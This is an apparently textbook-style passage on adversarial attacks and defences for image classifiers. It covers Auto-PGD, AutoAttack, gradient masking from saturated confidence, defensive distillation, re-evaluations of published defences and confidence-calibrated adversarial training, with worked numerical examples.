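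| 87 | 7 | 6 | 4 | Yes | 1/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Yes | 1/255 |

At iteration 70, the loss has risen often enough to satisfy the 75% rule, but a few large falls have cancelled the gains. The second condition detects this pattern, which is typical of a cycle. The checkpoint at iteration 99 has no effect because it comes after the last update in the published algorithm.

Auto-PGD returns the image with the highest loss, which may not be the first misclassified image it found. With cross-entropy loss, this is the image for which the classifier assigns the lowest probability to the correct class.

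### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at each of three step sizes ($\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$). Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison with three losses: the cross-entropy, the logit margin that Carlini and Wagner had used, and a new loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which does not change when all the logits are multiplied by the same number.

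The second column of the table gives the number of models on which Auto-PGD did better than all six versions of PGD. The last two columns give the average robust accuracy over the 43 models, where a lower number means a stronger attack. The best single version of PGD used momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$.

| Loss | Auto-PGD wins (of 43) | Best fixed-step version | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
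| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 37 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The wins are more impressive than they look, because the best of the six versions varied by model and a user would not know in advance which to pick. But adapting the step size gains only one or two percentage points on average, while changing the loss from cross-entropy to either of the others lowers Auto-PGD's average by about five points.

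Auto-PGD lost mostly on models where the extreme fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best, although that step did much worse than smaller ones on most other models. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are uninformative and attacks fail even though errors exist. With such a large step, PGD jumps around the whole box in a partly informed random search, which can work better than following a misleading gradient. Auto-PGD also begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, but it shortens them when the loss fails to rise and then searches around the best point so far. This helps little if the loss is a poor guide to where the errors are.

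Doldo and colleagues report that Auto-PGD often does about as well as fixed-step PGD or worse, and that on ImageNet a fixed step typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by a full ensemble of attacks. This can be reconciled with the 43-model comparison, where Auto-PGD's average advantage was also about 1%. Doldo and colleagues also allow PGD thousands of iterations, which gives small steps time to converge. Auto-PGD seems most useful when iterations are limited or when nobody has tuned the step size for the model.

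### AutoAttack

A better step size cannot help much when the gradient itself is misleading. Croce and Hein therefore combined Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently. The resulting ensemble, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one chosen wrong class at a time, repeated for nine classes
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes
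- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image

The three gradient attacks use 100 iterations per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. All settings are fixed in advance, so researchers testing their own defence cannot weaken the attack by choosing poor settings.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. Three models with published figures between 30% and 64% fell to zero, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points and kept 44.04%. AutoAttack's figure was higher than the published one for only one model, by 0.03 points, and that model's original paper had used 180 restarts of a 200-iteration attack.

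The next table compares the four attacks, each used alone. The last column gives the largest gap, on any model, between each attack and the strongest of the four.

| Attack | Models below their published accuracy (of 49) | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | Less than 12 |
| FAB | 39 | 59 |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 |

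The 89-point gap comes from a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy was 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the DLR attack. Both attacks used Auto-PGD, so the cross-entropy attack failed because of its loss, not its step size.

One defence shows why an attack without gradients is worth including. Its designers deliberately made the classifier discontinuous, so that its output jumps as the image changes, and reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB found no errors, and neither of the two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack reduced the accuracy below 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for longer, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, only 8.0% of a sample of 500 images survived, less than half of AutoAttack's figure.

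Some defences add randomness, so their prediction for the same image can change between runs. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and measured accuracy over five runs. Accuracy was lower than published for all nine models, by more than 10 points for seven of them. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary, where a small random change in the classifier can restore the correct label. An attack on a randomised classifier therefore benefits from going deeper into the wrong region. The cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD worked best.

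Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) why it should not be the only one. They broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of how a defence works. No single strategy was enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers still usually measure robustness with AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack's four attacks on 1,024 validation images per model.

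### Later changes to the search

Most later work has kept Auto-PGD's rule for the length of the step and changed something else. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, changed the direction. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), adds a multiple of the previous direction $s^{(k-1)}$ to the current gradient $g^{(k)}$:

$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta\, s^{(k-1)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{-g^{(k)} \cdot (g^{(k-1)} - g^{(k)})}{s^{(k-1)} \cdot (g^{(k-1)} - g^{(k)})}.$$

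The image then moves along the sign of $s^{(k)}$. Suppose the gradient and the direction were both (2, 1) at the last iteration and the gradient is now (−1, 2). The old gradient minus the new one is (3, −1), so $\beta = 5/5 = 1$ and the new direction is (1, 3). PGD would now lower the first intensity, but ACG raises it.

Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG on 64 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD on all but one. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the models. On the one model they timed, the single run took less than a third as long as the five. The gains are small in absolute terms. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, with five runs each, ACG's success rate ranged from 0.21 points below Auto-PGD's to 1.01 points above it. ACG's search moved farther at each step than Auto-PGD's and switched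 more often between wrong classes. Auto-PGD's success rate levelled off early, whereas ACG was still finding new errors at the end.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) corrects $\beta$ in some iterations, depending on the ratio of the gradient to the conjugate gradient. This adds another 0.1–0.4% to ACG's performance. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) picks starting directions to suit each network, adjusts the number of iterations as it goes, and abandons images that seem hard to attack. This saves time, but any error near an abandoned image is not counted.

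*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) returns to the step size and argues that the sign function keeps PGD from converging. The function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so a pixel intensity changes by the same amount whether its gradient is almost zero or large. The paper instead scales the gradient by its accumulated history, as in AdaGrad, a standard optimiser that divides each entry by the square root of the sum of its squared past and current values.

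If the loss in the two-intensity example is minus the squared distance from the peak, AdaGrad's first step is the same as PGD's, from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The gradient is smaller there, so the second step goes only to about (0.66, 0.22) and the third to (0.72, 0.33), inside the misclassified area. The nominal step size is 0.5 throughout, the same value that made PGD cycle.

### What the path of an attack reveals

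Auto-PGD uses changes in the loss to decide how far to move. Researchers have also studied an attack's whole path for signs of how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the paths of a 20-step PGD attack on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It compared three versions of one small network that differed only in their training. The accuracies in the table come from a separate, stronger test with three restarts.

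| Training | Unaltered images | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose almost identically for the two adversarially trained networks, to averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ differed by 60 points, so Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. Steps-to-failure, the number of iterations before the label first changes, separated the models better. The ordinary network typically failed at the first step, the network trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ failed at widely varying steps, and many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

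However, Durgule recorded these loss curves and failure times at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar loss curves. Steps-to-failure also has a built-in advantage, because the share of images that never fail is a measure of robust accuracy.

The networks differed more clearly in the direction of their gradients. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The more robust network had less consistent gradients, so a smooth path is not a sign of robustness. These results come from one dataset, a network with two convolutional layers, and a single recorded path for each of 3,000 images per model.

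### The leading defences in 2026

In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. The best in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench had 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) re-tested several leading models with attack settings that differed from the official ones. In those tests, a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 74.1%. On 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, robust accuracy was 58.5% for a network by Amini and colleagues and 58.3% for one by Xu and colleagues, a difference of about ten images. The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at this budget had 27.6%.

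Wang also reports higher figures, 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on ImageNet, after replacing the last layer of these networks. The new layer assigns each image to the class whose typical features are closest to its own, and estimates those features partly from the other images in the same batch. This step makes the output discontinuous and the gradients unreliable. Wang therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins for the network, tested the resulting images on the real one, and also ran Square Attack. These checks are sensible, but they could miss errors that the stand-ins do not share, so the gain of about two points is less certain than the original scores.

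Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claim 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. Their network passes information between units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. Because of this, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, so the score is not directly comparable with the main leaderboard. Two of their checks look reassuring. PGD found more errors with more iterations, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving 81.81% accuracy. If the gradients were useless, Square Attack would probably have been stronger.

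In a third, less favourable check, Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50 and tested their own network on them. Its accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack never used their network's gradients, yet it found more errors than AutoAttack did with full access. They acknowledge that 76.63% is not a worst-case figure and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

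## When saturated confidence hides errors from the attack

Most gradient attacks find errors by following the slope of the loss. On a very confident network, this slope can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack then stays where it started. The network looks robust even if the decision boundary is very close to the image.

### How the gradient vanishes

The cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the correct class's probability, has the gradient

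$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla f_k.$$

The first term lowers the correct logit and the others raise the wrong ones. The weights on the wrong logits sum to $1-p_y$, so as confidence in the correct class approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero. This happens regardless of how steep the logits are or how close the boundary is.

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not harm an l-infinity attack, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry, and $10^{-80}$ has the same sign as 0.1. But networks typically compute with 32-bit numbers, where a number within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1 rounds to 1, and a positive number much smaller than $10^{-45}$ rounds to 0.

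The table shows the effect of multiplying the logits (4, 2, 0), where the first class is correct, by 10 and by 100. The predicted label is the same in every row.

| Logits | Exact value of $1-p_1$ | $p_1$ in 32 bits | $p_2$ in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| (40, 20, 0) | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| (400, 200, 0) | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | 1 | 0 |

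In the second row the confidence has rounded to 1, so the term that lowers the correct logit is zero. The attack can still raise the second logit, but its steps no longer depend on how they change the first. In the third row every weight is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the image. This happens when the top logit leads the next by a little over 100.

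### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a perturbation budget of 0.031, after dividing all the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Division doesn't change the predicted labels, so the same errors existed within the budget each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradients, and robust accuracy under the same attack was much lower.

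Their other tests of this network, all with the original logits, show how large the mistake can be. The PGD rows cover Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD with a fixed step size.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 78.94% |
| PGD, DLR loss | 44–57% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 47.99% |
| PGD, margin loss | 40–42% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% |

All seven cross-entropy attacks left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, although their fixed step sizes differed by a factor of up to 20. This agreement is suspicious, and we would expect it if the attacks never changed most of the images.

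Atzmon and colleagues had not made this mistake on CIFAR-10, where they published a robust accuracy of 43.17%. For their MNIST network, they published 97.35%, close to the 98.79% that Auto-PGD measured with the cross-entropy loss, but AutoAttack reduced it to 90.85%.

A failed attack on a very confident network is therefore weak evidence that no error is nearby. AutoAttack's single cross-entropy run failed on 79.67% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but its other three attacks found errors for about half of those. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the same attack failed on 44.75% of images, and the other three found errors for fewer than 2% of those, so its failure was much stronger evidence there.

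### The margin loss and the DLR loss

Attackers can avoid the problem by leaving out the softmax. The margin loss, which forms part of the Carlini and Wagner objective, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k \neq y} f_k - f_y.$$

The difference $f_2 - f_1$ is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. For the three sets of logits above, it equals −2, −20 and −200. Its gradient is $\nabla f_2 - \nabla f_1$, with no probability factor to shrink it. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies this gradient by 100 and does not change its sign.

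The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. For example, a designer could make the logits so small that their gradients round to zero. Their DLR loss avoids this by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{f_y - \max_{k \neq y} f_k}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

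where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For (4, 2, 0) this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5. For (40, 20, 0) it is −20/40, and for (400, 200, 0) it is −200/400, so the loss is −0.5 every time. Adding the same number to all the logits makes no difference either. The label has the same two properties.

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it can be positive only for a misclassified image. The denominator also steers the attack toward images where one wrong class is close to the top and well ahead of the rest. For example, the logits (4, 3, 0) and (4, 3, 2.9) have the same margin, but their DLR losses are −0.25 and about −0.91.

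This denominator fails for an attack aimed at a particular wrong class $t$ when $t$ has the third-highest logit, because the numerator and denominator are then equal and the loss stays at −1, with no gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that replaces $f_{(3)}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. With logits (4, 2, 0, −2) and the third class as the target, the loss becomes −4/5 and can change.

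Neither the margin loss nor DLR always finds more errors. Croce and Hein compared them on 43 models. Robust accuracy measured with the margin loss was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, meaning that the margin loss found fewer errors, and never more than 5 points lower. They recommend DLR because its failures are less severe. On the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues, however, the margin loss found more errors, even though only DLR ignores scale.

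### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturated confidence is older than these losses. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network on the softened answers of another. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, such as 100, before the softmax.
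2. Record its probabilities for every training image. For a handwritten 7, these soft labels might be 0.8 for "7" and 0.2 for "1".
3. Use the soft labels to train another network of the same size, again dividing its logits by $T$.
4. Use the second network without the division.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of their attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to smaller gradients, which distillation had reduced by a factor of $10^{30}$. But small gradients of the probabilities do not show that the boundary has moved, as the example with three logits makes clear.

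Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to the network's last step. A network that has its logits divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the division is removed. On MNIST, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

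The attack that Papernot and colleagues used turns a few pixels fully on or off to reach a chosen wrong label. It fails with gradients from the softmax output because they round to zero. It also fails with gradients from the logits, because it treats all changes in logits as equally important, a mistake that larger logits make worse. For example, it would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the logit of the least likely class by 15, even though that class would still have almost no probability.

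Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before the softmax and slightly changed how the attack ranks pixels. The attack's success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed an average of 36 pixels. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distillation, but the results give no evidence that distillation helped.

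A later attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, penalises logits directly and succeeded on every image tested from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results still suggest a small benefit from distillation. For randomly chosen target classes, it increased the average l2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The boundary may have moved outward a little, but much less than an attack success rate of 0.5% had implied. High-confidence adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled network, even though finding them required no gradients from it.

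*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also withstands the fast gradient sign method. Zero gradients do not fully explain this result, because the defence still worked against the method after the logits were divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a modified version.

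### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Saturation is only one cause of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design inevitably causes masking. They described three causes and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no usable derivative or because of numerical problems such as rounding. The attacker runs the network as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation for the faulty step when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image slightly, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing.
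- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** arise when the defence passes the image through a very long computation, such as an optimisation loop. The attacker can rewrite the problem to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, reducing four to 0% accuracy. The other two defences used adversarial training, and one of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

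Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack finds more errors than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

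The CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues clearly shows the second sign when tested with only cross-entropy, since the gradient attack left 79.67% accuracy and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 47.99%. A gradient of exactly zero would also produce the third and fifth signs, because the attack could not move the image however large its budget. The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues also showed the second sign, in the test with images from a separate ResNet-50.

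A defence without these signs may still obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it cannot be conclusive. They study defences that inject random noise into the network.

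### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that masks gradients without a saturated softmax. It copies a CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, adds noise and small random shifts, and feeds all the copies to the network together. It then combines predictions from several layers, because an attack that makes the last layer's prediction wrong often leaves the earlier layers' predictions correct.

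A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from that class's scores. It then takes a middle-ranked score for each class, such as the median. In the invented example below, an attack has fooled only layer C. The arrows go from the original logits to the scores after both subtractions.

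| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 → 0 | 3 → −2 | 0 → −1 |
| Layer B | 4 → 0 | 1 → −3 | 0 → 0 |
| Layer C | 0 → −20 | 20 → 0 | 1 → −15 |
| Mean of the logits | 3 | 8 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −2 | −1 |

A plain mean would choose "dog" because of one extreme logit, while CrossMax chooses "cat". The example also suggests why the rule is hard to attack with gradients. The score for "dog" comes from layer A alone, so a small change to the "dog" logit in layer B or C does not affect it. As the image changes, a different layer can supply the median, and the gradient then changes abruptly.

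Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have been the best published results. They also found that attacks on the network produced changes a person could recognise as features of the target class, which they took as a sign of real robustness.

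In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network with the official code and attacked it with known techniques. Each PGD row in the table adds something to the attack in the row above. All figures are averages over ten runs on 100 test images per dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
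| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + a plain mean instead of CrossMax during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + a margin-type loss, more averaging and other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from searching for adversarial images on a copy of the network without CrossMax, then testing them on the real network. Combining the last attack with a version of Auto-PGD lowered the final figures slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%. With only 100 images, the true figure for CIFAR-10 could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%, still far below 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with adversarial training because the designers of those versions had not released them.

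Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the re-evaluation's original code allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the budget. The code ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's changes against the previous attack's output instead of the original photograph. The figures above come from the corrected attack, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and checked them with a separate program. Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that respect the limit. This is true only in the sense that roughly one image in nine survived the corrected attack on CIFAR-10.

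They also checked whether the attacks in the original evaluation could find errors that were certain to exist. This test replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has a misclassified neighbour within the budget. Sound attacks should succeed every time, but the original ones succeeded only 60% of the time. The test might miss a saturated softmax, because replacing the last layer can also remove the large weights that cause the saturation. Dividing the logits by a constant and repeating the attack checks for saturation more directly.

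## Rejecting low-confidence inputs, and attacks that maximise confidence

A system with a reject option gives no answer when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. This stops attacks that end at the decision boundary, where two classes tie.

Attackers can respond to a reject option by moving the input farther past the decision boundary, for example by using the Carlini and Wagner attack with a larger margin $\kappa$. Where the logits are steep, the extra distance is small. Attackers may also use the reject option itself, by making the system reject an image it would have labelled correctly.

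### Ten detectors, re-tested

Because attackers can control the classifier's confidence, many researchers looked for other properties that would reveal an attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors based on such properties, taken from seven papers. Some were neural networks trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. Others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on the classifier's internal values.

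Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their papers reported, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. For example, one detector, which used the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Attacks designed for each detector then defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. For several of them, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class for "attacked". If $D$ is the detector's output, positive for suspicious images, the extra logit is

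$$f_{\text{extra}}(x) = \big(D(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j f_j(x).$$

If the logits are (4, 2, 0) and $D = 0.5$, the extra logit is 6, which is the highest, so the merged classifier flags the image. If $D = -0.5$, the extra logit is 2, and the merged classifier outputs the first class. An attack that gives a wrong class the highest logit therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. For the detector that used inner layers, fooling both raised the average l2 perturbation from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

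The merged loss failed against a detector that ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied. The detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. It computed the variation from softmax probabilities and, as with the probability-based penalties described earlier, no constant $c$ worked. Carlini and Wagner needed a different loss to defeat it.

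Some apparent signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. One detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of ordinary digits are almost always exactly zero, and attacks changed them slightly. The same test showed no difference on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how typical an image's internal features were of its assigned class, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original photograph 80% of the time.

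### Maximising confidence in a wrong class

A confidence threshold needs its own kind of test, because the usual attacks pursue a slightly different goal. PGD with the cross-entropy loss looks for the lowest probability of the correct class. Suppose it has found two misclassified versions of an image, with the correct class listed first:

- Version A has probabilities (0.01, 0.50, 0.49) and a loss of 4.6.
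- Version B has probabilities (0.08, 0.92, 0.00) and a loss of 2.5.

The attack returns version A, which has the higher loss. A system with a threshold of 0.9 rejects version A but would have accepted version B. This could not happen with only two classes, because lowering one probability raises the other by the same amount.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019) proposed testing confidence thresholds with attacks that maximise confidence directly. Their method aims at each wrong class in turn and keeps the most confident error, which takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. The goal is

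$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{k \neq y}\; p_k(x+\delta).$$

The threshold does not appear in this formula, so one run tests every threshold. If the most confident error has a confidence of 0.97, the attack succeeds for any threshold up to 0.97. But an attack that follows the gradient of $p_k$ can stall on a saturated network.

### Training confidence to fade

Ordinary adversarial training requires full confidence in the correct label throughout the perturbation budget but sets no requirement beyond it, so a confident error can lie just outside. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) proposed training the network to become less confident as an attack moves the image away from the original photograph, so that a confidence threshold can reject the attacked image.

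In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their true labels. The other half consists of images that an attack has changed to maximise confidence in a wrong class. The target for an attacked image is a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1,\, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

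Here $e_y$ gives the correct class probability 1, and $1/K$ gives every class the same probability. The exponent $\rho$ (rho) sets how quickly the target becomes uniform. The table shows the targets for ten classes with $\rho = 10$, the value Stutz and colleagues used.

| Share of the budget used | $\lambda$ | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
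| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The target confidence falls steeply. With a budget of 0.03, it is already below a half after a change of a tenth of the budget, which is less than one of the 255 intensity steps.

Stutz and colleagues give a small example in which this target removes a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose there are only two possible images, exactly $\varepsilon$ apart, with different labels, and the first appears 70% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so the classifier does best by giving both images the first label, which is wrong 30% of the time. CCAT's target at distance $\varepsilon$ is a uniform prediction, so the classifier can still learn both labels from the unaltered images.

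At test time, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold to accept at least 99% of correctly classified clean images. They chose it using only clean images. For the CCAT network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

### An attack that keeps only the steps that help

To test CCAT, Stutz and colleagues used a version of PGD that maximises confidence in any wrong class. If a step doesn't increase that confidence, the attack goes back to the previous image and divides the step size by 1.1.

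The trace below uses the earlier two-intensity example, in which fixed-step PGD cycled. The wrong-class confidence is 0.95 minus the distance from the peak at (0.75, 0.3). The search starts at (0, 0), where this confidence is 0.14. To keep the trace short, the search halves the step size after each failure and omits momentum, which the real attack uses.

| Attempt | Step size | Point tried | Wrong-class confidence | Kept? |
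|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.63 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.56 | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.75 | No |
| 5 | 0.125 | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.875 | No |
| 6 | 0.0625 | (0.75, 0.3125) | 0.94 | Yes |

A system with a threshold of 0.92 would reject the image from attempt 3 but accept the one from attempt 6.

Auto-PGD, by contrast, accepts steps that worsen its objective and reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints. An attack that checks every step can react immediately, but it needs an extra pass through the network each time. It also can never cross an area of lower confidence to reach a higher peak, so its starting point matters more.

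The results on SVHN depended heavily on the attack. The next table gives error rates after rejection for perturbations of up to 0.03. Each attack started from the original photograph, except in the last two rows.

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 300 iterations, every step kept | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| 200 iterations, only improvements kept | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 iterations, only improvements kept | 49.9% | 22.8% |
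| 2,000 iterations, only improvements kept | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| The same 2,000 iterations from a random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| Seven different attacks combined | 56.0% | 39.1% |

CCAT makes errors on 2.1% of clean SVHN images after rejection, so the attack in the first row added almost no errors. If that had been the only test, the defence would have looked nearly perfect. The attack probably failed because CCAT trains the confidence to be nearly flat over most of the allowed box. A random start usually lands in this flat region, where the gradient gives little guidance, whereas the confidence changes steeply at the original photograph.

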